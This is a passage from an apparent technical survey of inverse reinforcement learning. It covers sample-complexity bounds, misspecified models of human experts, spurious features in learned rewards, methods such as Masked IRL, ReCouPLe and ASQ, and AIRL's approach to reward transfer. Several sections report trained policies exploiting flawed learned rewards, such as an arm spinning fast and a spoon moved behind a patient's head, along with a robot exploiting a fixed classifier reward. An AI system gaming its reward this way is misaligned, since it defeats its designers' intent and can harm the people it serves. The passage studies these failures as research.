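If the dynamics are the same at every step, one factor of H disappears and the lower bound falls to about 6,800.

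These are worst cases. In one of the tasks Metelli and colleagues constructed for their proof, nearly every action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. One action the expert does not take is very slightly more likely to reach the good state, and the learner has to find out which one. Tasks where actions have obvious effects should need far fewer queries, though Metelli and colleagues leave open what makes a particular task easy or hard.

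Also, the bound counts simulator queries, not human demonstrations. In each query, the learner picks a state, an action and a step, and the simulator returns the next state. The main theorem assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so all 68,000 queries go towards learning the dynamics. The feasible set depends on which actions the expert ever takes, but not on how often. An expert who always acts the same way in the same situation would reveal the whole policy in 2,000 observations, one for each state at each step. Even these would be hard to collect from people, since we can't place a driver in any traffic situation we like.

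*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) gives an earlier lower bound for the easier goal of finding a single reward that reproduces the expert's policy. This bound grows as n log n, where n is the number of states.

Restricting the form of the reward often reduces ambiguity, but it can make the feasible set much harder to estimate. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and an expert chooses between two buttons. The chosen button leads to state G 51% of the time and to state B otherwise, while the other leads to each half the time. The expert's choice implies that G is at least as good as B, but if we estimate 49% instead of 51%, we conclude the opposite. If the true rewards are 1 for G and −1 for B, every reward function in our estimated set is then wrong by at least 1 in at least one state. Metelli and colleagues give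 an example of this kind and show that similar jumps occur when rewards must stay the same over time or leave a minimum margin between the best action and the rest. If rewards can depend on the action and the step, the set changes only gradually as the estimate changes.

### When the dataset is fixed

Most users of IRL have recordings and cannot collect more. What they can learn then depends on coverage, the share of possible states and actions that the recordings include. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies this case with two datasets, one from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state and one from someone who may explore more widely.

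If nobody in the recordings tries an action, even endless recordings of the same kind won't show where it leads. Suppose the recordings are of a commuter who always buys a ticket and rides to work. We might guess that buying a ticket loses 1 point and being at work earns many. But the recordings never show what happens to someone who boards without a ticket. If that person would also get to work, then buying a ticket is a mistake under our guess. We therefore can't be sure the guess is in the feasible set.

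Lazzati and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. If we have data only from the expert, every reward that is certain to be feasible gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same situation. Such a reward can't represent accepting less now for a benefit later. It does little more than reward the learner for copying the expert, and Lazzati and colleagues accept that this brings IRL close to behaviour cloning. The remedy is to learn what happens when someone takes the alternative actions. If we also had recordings of inspectors throwing people without tickets off the train, a reward in which the ticket costs something could be certain to be feasible.

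Because partial coverage makes it impossible to recover the exact feasible set, Lazzati and colleagues estimate an inner set and an outer set. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under all dynamics consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. One of their algorithms, PIRLO, also allows for sampling error by shrinking the inner set and enlarging the outer set. It can check a reward from any other IRL method and classify it as almost certainly feasible, almost certainly infeasible, or undetermined by the data. The researchers tried PIRLO on highway driving data with rewards that people could interpret.

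In their bounds, the data needed to learn the dynamics grows with 1/ε², as before, but the number of demonstrations doesn't depend on ε. This is because, when the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, one example of each situation the expert reaches is enough. If the rarest of these occurs in one trajectory out of 100, about 350 trajectories give a 97% chance of seeing it. If it occurs in one out of 10,000, we need about 35,000 for the same chance. This is a problem for safety, because emergencies are rare and we would most want to know what the expert does in them.

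### Large worlds and a softer target

Driving involves too many states for anyone to observe each one. Ordinary reinforcement learning can deal with this by assuming structure such as a linear MDP, in which the dynamics and the reward are weighted sums of known features. The data needed then depend on the number of features, not the number of states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that, even under this assumption, an algorithm estimating the feasible set must observe the expert in a number of states that grows in proportion to the total.

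A later proof by Lazzati and colleagues shows why with a simple task. Suppose there are a million states, and the expert makes one choice between two actions. The first action earns θ in every state and the second earns 0, so the reward depends on one unknown number. If the expert chooses the first action in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. But if the expert chooses the second action in even one state, only θ = 0 makes both choices optimal. We can't rule out such an exception until we have checked all million states.

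This looks like a fault in the target more than a shortage of data. An expert who takes the first action in 999,999 states out of a million would, on any sensible reading, prefer it. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a score, which they call (non)compatibility:

score of r = best achievable value under r − value of the expert's policy under r

A score of zero means the reward is in the feasible set. If θ = 1 and all states are equally likely, the expert with one exception scores one millionth.

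They illustrate the score with a person who can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup. The person's true rewards are 1, 0.99 and −1, so they always choose the muffin. A reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake falls outside the feasible set but scores only 0.01. A reward of −1 for the muffin and cake and 1 for the soup scores 2. However, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, even though it gives the highest value to the soup, which the person dislikes. The score doesn't reflect this error because the demonstrations only show the person eating the muffin.

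In a linear MDP with d features, their algorithm CATY-IRL can score any reward to within ε using demonstrations of the order of

(H³d / ε²) × log(1/δ)

as well as exploration of the order of (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) episodes. Neither number depends on S. CATY-IRL uses the demonstrations to estimate the expert's average features, exactly as Abbeel and Ng did, so the saving comes largely from going back to a question about performance. It also only judges rewards that someone proposes. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that the linear assumption is too strong for many real applications, and they leave experiments to others.

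### Is it harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

In worlds with few states, IRL roughly needs more data than standard reinforcement learning (RL), but not prohibitively more. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) gives an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset. The amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the world and a measure of coverage, which compares how often a policy of interest visits each situation with how often the dataset does. In this sense, the paper concludes, IRL is "not much harder than standard RL". The algorithm uses a principle from standard RL called pessimism, deliberately underestimating rewards where data are thin so that planning isn't misled by rewards that look high only because of error.

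According to its bounds for small worlds, CATY-IRL needs on the order of (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ) episodes of exploration to score a handful of candidate rewards, the same as for finding a good policy when the reward is known. To score every possible reward, it needs on the order of (H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)). With 100 states and δ = 0.03, that is about 30 times as many episodes, ignoring constants. An ordinary learner needs just as many if it has to explore before it is given the reward, so most of the extra exploration comes from not knowing which reward will matter.

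The difference is more serious in large state spaces. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that when IRL targets the feasible set, it needs stronger structural assumptions than ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Guarantees for an expert who acts partly at random

All these results on the feasible set concern optimal experts. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) studied an entropy-regularised expert in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Their method first fits a policy to the recordings (behaviour cloning) and takes the logarithm of its probabilities. Many rewards fit that policy, as Cao and colleagues showed, so the method picks the reward whose square has the smallest average over the situations the expert visits.

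If a fixed number of parameters can describe the expert's policy exactly, the squared error of this reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps. Steps close together in a recording resemble each other, so the useful amount of data is N divided by the time the process takes to forget where it started. Without such a simple description, progress can be far slower. If the policy varies smoothly with d continuous state variables, the squared error shrinks at a rate of about

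N^(−2β/(2β+d))

where β measures the smoothness. With β = 1, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data if there are two state variables and about 4,000 times as much if there are ten. Belomestny and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the same exponent for a version of the problem in which the learner knows the shaping. Better algorithms can't escape this without further assumptions.

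The estimate also converges to the reward with the smallest average square, which need not be the true one. For the two-state world and the expert who presses the better button 71% of the time, we calculate that with unlimited data the method returns 0.27 for staying in R, −0.22 for leaving it, −0.17 for leaving L and −0.67 for staying there. Under this reward, the expert's choice of button matters slightly more than its state, whereas under the true reward the button earns nothing. Belomestny and colleagues state clearly that they are choosing a representative reward and have not removed the ambiguity.

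### Wrong assumptions about the expert

These guarantees also hold only if the expert chooses actions the way the algorithm's model says. If the model is wrong (misspecification), more data can make us more confident in the wrong reward function.

Suppose a driver picks the wrong action 5% of the time through clumsiness, whatever is at stake, so they are as likely to run a red light as to choose the slower lane. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality, in which worse mistakes are rarer, infers from the equal error rates that the two mistakes are equally bad. It estimates that each lowers the reward by 2.9, in units of the assumed noise. The standard error is about 0.46 after 100 observations of each choice and about 0.05 after 10,000. The extra data make the estimate more precise, but the algorithm still treats running a red light as no worse than choosing the slower lane.

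An algorithm that assumes a perfectly optimal driver does worse still, because more data can make its answer less accurate. It treats any action the driver ever takes as one of the best available. With ten observations of red lights, there is a 60% chance that the driver stops every time, in which case the algorithm correctly infers that stopping is best. With a thousand, the driver will almost certainly run a light at least once, and the algorithm must then infer that running the light is just as good as stopping.

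Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions are harmless. Let g be the rule by which the expert actually turns a reward into behaviour, and let f be the rule that the algorithm assumes. If the true reward is R*, then with unlimited data the algorithm settles on a reward R_H for which

f(R_H) = g(R*)

They proved that the mistake is harmless exactly when, for every reward, the expert behaves as the assumed model would with an equivalent reward. Which rewards count as equivalent depends on the use. Someone who only wants the best policy can treat two rewards as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. Someone with stricter needs may require the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order, which happens only if they differ by potential shaping, positive rescaling and S′-redistribution.

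The assumption of Boltzmann rationality is fairly robust by the first standard. If the expert takes the best action more often than any other, the algorithm will infer that this action is best, even if the noise doesn't have the form the Boltzmann model assumes. The clumsy driver's most common action at a red light is to stop, so the learned reward still has the right optimal policy. It fails the stricter standard because it is wrong about how bad the other policies are. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational and only the assumed amount of noise is wrong, the reward is just rescaled, which is harmless by both standards.

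A wrong discount factor can cause more serious errors. Suppose a person with a γ of 0.5 takes a prize worth 1 now over a prize worth 2 three steps later, which is worth only 0.25 to them today. An algorithm that assumes a γ of 0.9 infers that the later prize is worth at most 1.37, because otherwise the person would have waited. More demonstrations of the same choice would not correct this error.

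*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that very mild misspecification of the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In the two-state world, for example, an extremely noisy expert (λ = 100) presses the button for R only 50.2% of the time. Distinguishing this from chance would take about a quarter of a million recorded presses. If the expert also has a slight habit that lowers the figure to 49.8%, an algorithm that doesn't account for the habit infers that L is the better state. A planner that maximises this reward would then stay in L and earn one point less at every step.

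Real people fit none of the standard models exactly. Skalse and Abate point to evidence that human data differ visibly from data simulated with these models, and they doubt that anyone will ever build a correctly specified model of human behaviour, except perhaps in narrow domains. Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), give the example of someone who studies every night to do well on a test. If the recording stops before the test, or the algorithm assumes that people plan only a few days ahead, the natural inference is that the student enjoys studying. That inference would predict the student's behaviour very well before the test, but would wrongly predict that the student keeps studying afterwards.

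### Can simplicity separate values from biases?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that an algorithm cannot infer a person's reward and biases together by looking for the simplest combination that explains their behaviour. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases. Behaviour shows only the combined effect of the two.

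An agent in the two-state world that always heads for R might be perfectly rational and like R. It might instead be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the action it values least, and hate R. Or it might want nothing and press the button that leads to R by reflex. These three descriptions are similarly complex and predict the same presses however many demonstrations we collect. The problem is worse for a real person, because a true account would have to describe both their values and their many biases. It is simpler to say that they rationally want to do exactly what they do, so a preference for simplicity will tend to favour that degenerate account over the true one.

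The argument is convincing if simplicity is the only assumption, but we can make others. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the anti-rational agent. People routinely make assumptions like this about each other, for instance when they treat regret as a sign that an action was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such assumptions have to come from something other than the behaviour. Researchers still disagree about how many are necessary and whether anyone can state them well enough.

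### Learning biases and combining experts

Researchers have tried adding known biases by hand. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), for example, modelled people who hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the biases from data instead. They trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated demonstrators with artificial biases in grid worlds. This could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a learned one introduced errors that outweighed the gain. The method also needed either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal, which is the kind of help Armstrong and Mindermann said it would need.

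Another approach is to consider only how far each demonstrator falls short of the best, without modeling biases. Lazzati and colleagues found that if we know a range for the expert's shortfall, learning the dynamics takes data of the same order as with an optimal expert.

Kim and colleagues proved that combining several demonstrators' declared limits can recover rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy, as long as their mistakes are varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards. Fitting one reward to everyone's behaviour by maximum likelihood can fail in this setting because it tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. They constructed cases in which a maximum-entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators both keep a fixed error, while the error of their own method becomes arbitrarily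 small.

This depends entirely on the declared limits. In the earlier example, a second person leaves R to visit L for one step and loses 0.9 points under the true reward. If we correctly declare that this person falls at most 1 point short, the true reward of 0 for L remains possible. If we declare a limit of 0.5, every remaining reward that assigns 1 to R assigns at least 0.44 to L. This rules out the true reward, and more recordings of either person cannot restore it.

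## Irrelevant features learned from few demonstrations

An IRL algorithm can learn the wrong features of a task even if it correctly models how the expert chooses actions. The learned reward overfits when it relies on features that merely accompanied success in the demonstrations. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) write in *Masked IRL* that IRL methods using the raw state instead of hand-picked features need many demonstrations to avoid this.

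### A table and a laptop

Suppose we teach a robot to carry a mug across a room. The short route passes a side table with a laptop on it. The long route avoids both but loses 2 points for the extra time. In ten recordings, the demonstrator takes the long route eight times. Under the maximum-entropy model, odds of 8 to 2 mean that the long route is better by ln 4, or about 1.4 points. The total penalty for passing the table and laptop must therefore be about 3.4 points, but we can't tell from the recordings how much of it comes from each.

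Suppose the demonstrator cared only about the laptop, and someone removes the table from the room and leaves the laptop on a stool beside the short route. A robot that puts the whole penalty on the table will carry the mug past the laptop. So will a robot that splits the penalty evenly, because the penalty for passing the laptop is then 1.7 points, less than the 2 points saved by taking the short route.

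If the laptop always sits on that table, more recordings from the same room won't show which of the two the demonstrator cares about. If it just happened to be there on the days of the recordings, a few more should be enough to tell. With the table bare, a demonstrator who cares only about the laptop takes the short route 88% of the time, compared with 20% for one who cares only about the table. Strictly, the mistake is overfitting to the sample only if further recordings would break the coincidence. The broader mistake is causal confusion, in which the reward depends on something that correlates with what the expert wants but isn't the reason for it. The Seaquest reward that relied on the score display is an example.

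Coincidences become much more common when a reward can depend on many details. Suppose the room has 100 irrelevant ones, such as whether a lamp is on, and each is equally likely to be one way or the other in any recording. The chance that a given detail matches the choice of route in all ten recordings is 1 in 1,024, so there is about a 9% chance that at least one does. A neural network can also represent rewards that depend on combinations of details, such as whether the lamp and the radio are both on or both off. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, about five on average will match the route in all ten recordings. Rules based on these pairs fit the recordings better than the true reward does, because the true reward can explain the demonstrator's two short trips only as random lapses. With 20 recordings, the expected number of matching pairs falls to about 0.005.

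Behaviour cloning can also learn irrelevant features. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf in one of two directions, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, each direction usually appeared with a particular background colour. The robot often chose a direction based on the colour and succeeded only 44% of the time. Its success rate rose to 84% after the researchers traced the failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced the data.

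### High accuracy and a bad reward

When a classifier overfits, its accuracy drops on held-out examples, which warns the engineer. This check is less reliable for learned rewards because held-out demonstrations often contain the same coincidences as the training demonstrations. An agent trained on the reward also moves away from the demonstrated situations as it searches for whatever scores highest, and it may end up where the reward is badly wrong.

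*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied rewards learned from comparisons, not demonstrations. For each of three simulated tasks, a program used the true reward to compare 52,326 pairs of trajectories, and a neural network learned a reward from those comparisons. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

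| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so poor training of the policies doesn't explain these results. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but in the recordings speed was slightly correlated with success. This correlation did little harm to predictions about the recordings, where speeds were moderate, but the trained arm reached speeds far outside that range and received a large learned reward for them.

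The feeding robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. Most recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions rather than a smaller distance. The signed difference becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the network rewarded moving the spoon too far. Removing every irrelevant feature would not have fixed this, because the network misused a relevant one.

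Higher accuracy on held-out data didn't always mean a better reward. Tien and colleagues found that some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

### What penalties and priors can do

The usual defence against overfitting is regularisation, which penalises complicated or extreme fits. As with the correlated features in the fraud study, a penalty on the square of each weight would split the 3.4 points evenly, which sends the robot past the laptop. A penalty on absolute values would be the same for all the splits. A Bayesian prior that treats all features alike has the same weakness, since a bell-shaped prior on the weights amounts to a penalty on their squares. These methods help with the chance matches among lamps and radios because they penalise elaborate rules, but they don't help when the wrong rule is at least as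 simple as the right one. Tien and colleagues penalised large weights and stopped training when held-out predictions stopped improving, and still got the rewards in the table.

Another option is to give the reward fewer inputs. A state-only reward can't depend on the expert's actions, so it can't pick up coincidental patterns in them. This would have helped somewhat with the itch-scratching task, where the learned reward favoured particular movements of two joints. But the speed of the spinning arm is part of the state, so a state-only reward could still depend on it. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features from the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed.

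Removing too many features also hurts performance. In a version of the feeding task, the reward network could not observe the food. The policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, succeeding 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network could observe everything relevant. For itch scratching, neither more data, a larger network, nor removing irrelevant features was enough. The policy improved drastically only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratch. The most effective remedies therefore required someone to know in advance which features mattered.

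### Getting the relevant features from an instruction

Masked IRL, developed at MIT, takes that knowledge from a language model. A person demonstrates a task and gives an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the state, and marks each part of the state as relevant or irrelevant. A neural network then learns a reward that depends on both the state and the instruction by minimising

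IRL loss + λ Σ | r(state with part j altered) − r(state) |

where the sum runs over the irrelevant parts j and over the states in the demonstrations. The IRL loss is the usual maximum-entropy one. The second term adds random noise to one irrelevant part at a time and penalises the network if the reward changes. In the mug example, the instruction would make the table irrelevant, so the network would have to put the 3.4 points on the laptop.

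Hwang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm handing over a mug of coffee. The state was 19 numbers giving the gripper's position and orientation and the positions of the table, a laptop and a person. The simulated users could like, dislike or ignore each of five features, such as closeness to the laptop and the tilt of the mug, giving 242 possible preferences. The network trained on 40 of these preferences and then briefly on 30 others. Its score was the win rate, the share of pairs of unseen trajectories in which it ranked the better one higher.

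Masked IRL was compared with two baselines that use the same network. LC-RL, an earlier language-conditioned method, gives the network the instruction but has no masking term. Explicit masking sets every irrelevant part of the state to zero. Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. To reach a comparable win rate, LC-RL needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average, and explicit masking needed up to 33% more. The 4.7 figure is an average in the results but a maximum in the abstract ("up to 4.7 times"). The abstract also contains a claim of up to 15% better performance than earlier language-conditioned methods, without the task or measure.

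The method also needs more data than five demonstrations per preference suggests. With 40 training preferences, that comes to 200 demonstrations, all with instructions, and what the network learned from one preference could help with the next.

With clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant part of the state as relevant, but about 21% of the parts it marked were irrelevant. Explicit masking, which deletes the parts marked irrelevant, did poorly with these imperfect masks. Masked IRL still improved on LC-RL because it only discourages the network from using those parts. Vague instructions such as "Stay away" were harder, so a second language model, GPT-5, compared the demonstration with the shortest path to guess what the person meant. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76% of the time. Masked IRL with the clarified instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than LC-RL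 with the vague ones, but this gap combines the effects of masking and clarification. The masks for clarified instructions also missed about 12% of the relevant parts, which could include parts needed to keep someone safe.

Two experts guided a real robot arm by hand to give 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers then used each learned reward to choose the best of a set of test trajectories. For preferences outside the training set, the gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available was 45% smaller with Masked IRL than with LC-RL. This is encouraging, but choosing from a fixed set is an easy test because the robot cannot find a motion unlike any in the recordings, which is how the reaching arm failed.

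### Asking people for their reasons

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, ReCouPLe, which learns from a person's comparisons and the reasons for them instead of from demonstrations. Suppose a person always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. The reward could depend on size or colour, but a short reason, such as "because the box is larger", rules out colour.

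A language model turns the reason into a direction in a high-dimensional space. Another network turns each trajectory into a point in the same space, and ReCouPLe splits this point into one part along the reason's direction and one perpendicular to it. The reward has two corresponding parts. Training makes the part along the reason account for the person's choice. In the strict version, it also pushes the other part to be equal for the two trajectories, so that colour does not affect which one gets the higher reward.

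The main test used four simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the placing and pushing tasks. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward function scored the right trajectory higher. The table gives results for two of the tasks, with either numbers or images as input.

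| Method | Pick, numbers | Pull, numbers | Pick, images | Pull, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 54% | 87% | 17% | 5% |
| Comparisons from four tasks | 71% | 91% | 53% | 59% |
| Four tasks, reasons as an extra prediction target | 70% | 91% | 81% | 83% |
| Four tasks, ReCouPLe (strict) | 77% | 86% | 96% | 98% |

An accuracy of 5% is far worse than guessing, so the network was judging almost entirely by colour. Training on four tasks helped even without reasons, since no single colour was right in all of them. ReCouPLe helped more with images than with numbers as input, and with numbers it did slightly worse than the other four-task methods at pulling.

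Adding more comparisons did not make up for a lack of reasons. In a two-task version with numerical input, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task improved the other methods only marginally, while ReCouPLe's accuracy on picking rose to 91%. ReCouPLe did not need a reason for every comparison. With reasons for a quarter of them, its accuracy on picking was 78%, compared with 54% for one-task training without reasons.

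However, a program supplied all the reasons, and in the cube tasks it always named the right feature. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. People can also be mistaken about why they prefer something, and ReCouPLe would then build the mistake into the reward.

### Asking for the missing demonstrations

A robot could instead ask for demonstrations that fill the gaps. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. They might not care about the laptop, or they might care and have had too much else to think about. The researchers model the probability of a trajectory τ as proportional to

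exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

where φᵢ is the total of feature i along the trajectory, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it. Only the product of β and θ affects behaviour, so a person who doesn't care and a person who wasn't paying attention give the same demonstrations.

A method called ASQ measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature that the person controlled carefully should vary little. ASQ compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to the feature, and infers which features the person most probably neglected. The robot then names those features and asks for new demonstrations. ASQ learns the reward using the new demonstrations for the named features and the old ones for the rest.

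In simulation, the robot began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and then received up to five more. ASQ generally recovered a better reward than requests about randomly chosen features, but its advantage depended on which feature was neglected. When the simulated person neglected height above the table, the learned reward was good from the start, because attending to the other three features also happened to keep the cup low.

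The researchers also ran a study with 12 people and a real Franka arm. The robot asked for three demonstrations per task in each of three ways: with no guidance, after showing what it would currently do, or after naming the feature it was unsure about, which the experimenters ensured was always the right one. On average, naming the feature raised the normalised reward by 0.021, demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after the robot's own attempt lowered it by 0.016. These differences were statistically significant but small relative to the range of rewards among the test trajectories, which the researchers used to normalise the reward.

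Most of the benefit came from how the algorithm used the new demonstrations. Without ASQ's weighting, the demonstrations from people who had heard the explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the other groups' demonstrations did. When the weighting was applied to all three groups, they no longer differed significantly. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is only justified when the robot has told people what to attend to. That is reasonable, but better teaching still accounts for less of the gain than the headline comparison suggests. The explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five people preferred them, five preferred to see the robot's attempt and two preferred no guidance.

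### Borrowing from other tasks

Demonstrations of related tasks can show which features matter in general. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) gave a robot between 2 and 25 demonstrations of a new task, plus 200 demonstrations of each of several other tasks. The maze and block-stacking experiments each used three other tasks, and the experiment with tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer, used ten. Objects, the table or the robot started in different places each time, so the few demonstrations of the new task covered only a small part of the situations the robot would face.

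Their method, MPG, trains a classifier that looks at a demonstration and a state-action pair, and estimates the probability d that an expert at the demonstrated task would produce the pair. Expert behaviour from other tasks serves as negative examples, along with the robot's own attempts. The reward is

d(s,a) + λ[ p(s) − p(s′) ]

where p estimates how many steps a state is from the nearest expert state. The second term rewards the robot for getting back towards familiar ground. If γ is 1 and p stays fixed, this is potential shaping with Φ = −λp, so it makes learning easier without changing which policy is best. The information about the task itself comes from the classifier.

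MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average over nine tasks and did best on eight of them. Its success rate averaged 24.7 percentage points above that of the best of nine other methods on each task. Performance fell without demonstrations from the other tasks. On block stacking, using demonstrations from four other tasks instead of two helped, but using eight instead of four didn't. MPG needs few demonstrations of the new task only because it has hundreds or thousands from other tasks, and it also needs millions of steps of practice.

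### Copying behaviour from a few trajectories

Plenty of evidence shows that imitation can work with very little expert data. Ho and Ermon wrote that behaviour cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, and they designed GAIL, their adversarial method, to need less. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) explains part of GAIL's advantage: GAIL's classifier needs examples of both the expert and the learner, and a simulator supplies unlimited examples of the learner. The method in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) matches average features instead of training a classifier. Given one demonstration per task, without the expert's actions, it achieved higher average returns than behaviour cloning on ten simulated control tasks. GRACE needed only eight demonstrations per task in BabyAI.

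This requires the learner to practice, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) warns can be computationally demanding even in simulation. Reusing old experience reduces the amount of practice needed. In *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025), a simulated two-legged walker reached expert level within 200,000 steps, much faster than with GAIL. However, it had 100 expert trajectories, far more than a handful.

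The advantage over cloning isn't universal. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares theoretical bounds and finds that cloning can need less expert data when the expert always acts the same way in a given situation. In Liu and Zhang's experiments, GAIL succeeded 35.9% of the time and plain cloning 37.2%. The best version of cloning, which also used the other tasks' demonstrations, reached 40.7%. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, cloning, GAIL and a third method reached about 70% on average over five tasks. A few trajectories seem to be enough when the learner will face much the same situations as the expert, but not when the situations vary widely.

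We could infer little about the reward even from perfect imitation. In the original room, a robot that avoids the table and a robot that avoids the laptop both behave like the demonstrator. GAIL is a more extreme example. Once the learner's behaviour matches the expert's exactly, the optimal classifier assigns a probability of one half to every state-action pair it is given. The reward derived from it is then the same everywhere and contains no information about the task.

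The classifier is useful during training because it keeps adapting to the learner's mistakes. Liu and Zhang also tested DVD, a method that trains its classifier on demonstrations of all the tasks and then keeps it fixed while the robot practises. DVD succeeded only 14.6% of the time, and they attribute this to the robot learning to exploit the fixed reward.

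## Rewards tied to the dynamics they were learned in

A learned reward can use the right features and fit the demonstrations, but still lead to the right behaviour only under the dynamics it was learned in. This is overfitting to the environment, and more demonstrations from the same environment don't help.

### Exchanging the buttons

In the two-state world, the reward shaped by the value function gives 0 for pressing "switch" in L or "stay" in R, and −0.9 for the other two presses. Suppose someone rewires the buttons so that "stay" moves the agent to the other state and "switch" keeps it in place. The true reward is still 1 for each step that begins in R. An agent starting in L should now press "stay" once and then "switch" forever, which is worth 9.

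Under the shaped reward, pressing "switch" in L still scores 0, and no press anywhere scores more, so the agent keeps pressing it, never leaves L and earns a true return of 0. If it starts in R, it presses "stay", moves to L and remains there, earning a true return of 1 instead of 10.

This happens because the reward attaches its scores to buttons, and each score includes a bonus for where the button used to lead. Potential shaping preserves the best policy under any dynamics as long as the bonus depends on where the agent ends up. If we attached the same scores to destinations instead, giving 0 for any move that ends in R and −0.9 for any move that ends in L, the agent would still head for R after the rewiring.

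In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of those dynamics, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward comes within ε of the best possible value under the true reward. Some error is unavoidable when the demonstrations are finite.

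### Keeping the reward and discarding the shaping

The best-known attempt to prevent this kind of overfitting is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed for transfer. Like GAIL, it trains a classifier to tell the expert from the learner. To keep the classifier informative even when the two behave alike, AIRL builds the learner's policy π into it:

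D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [ exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s) ]

D is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert. The algorithm runs the policy, adjusts f so that D separates the expert's actions from the learner's, improves the policy using the reward log D − log(1 − D), and repeats. That reward simplifies to f − log π(a | s). Once the learner matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, as with GAIL, but here this means f equals the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action.

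A reward made of these log-probabilities would keep the agent in L after the rewiring, just as the shaped reward does. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The user keeps the function g as the reward. It depends only on the state, so it can't give extra reward for pressing a particular button. The function h is a potential that accounts for the reward shaping, and the user discards it after training.

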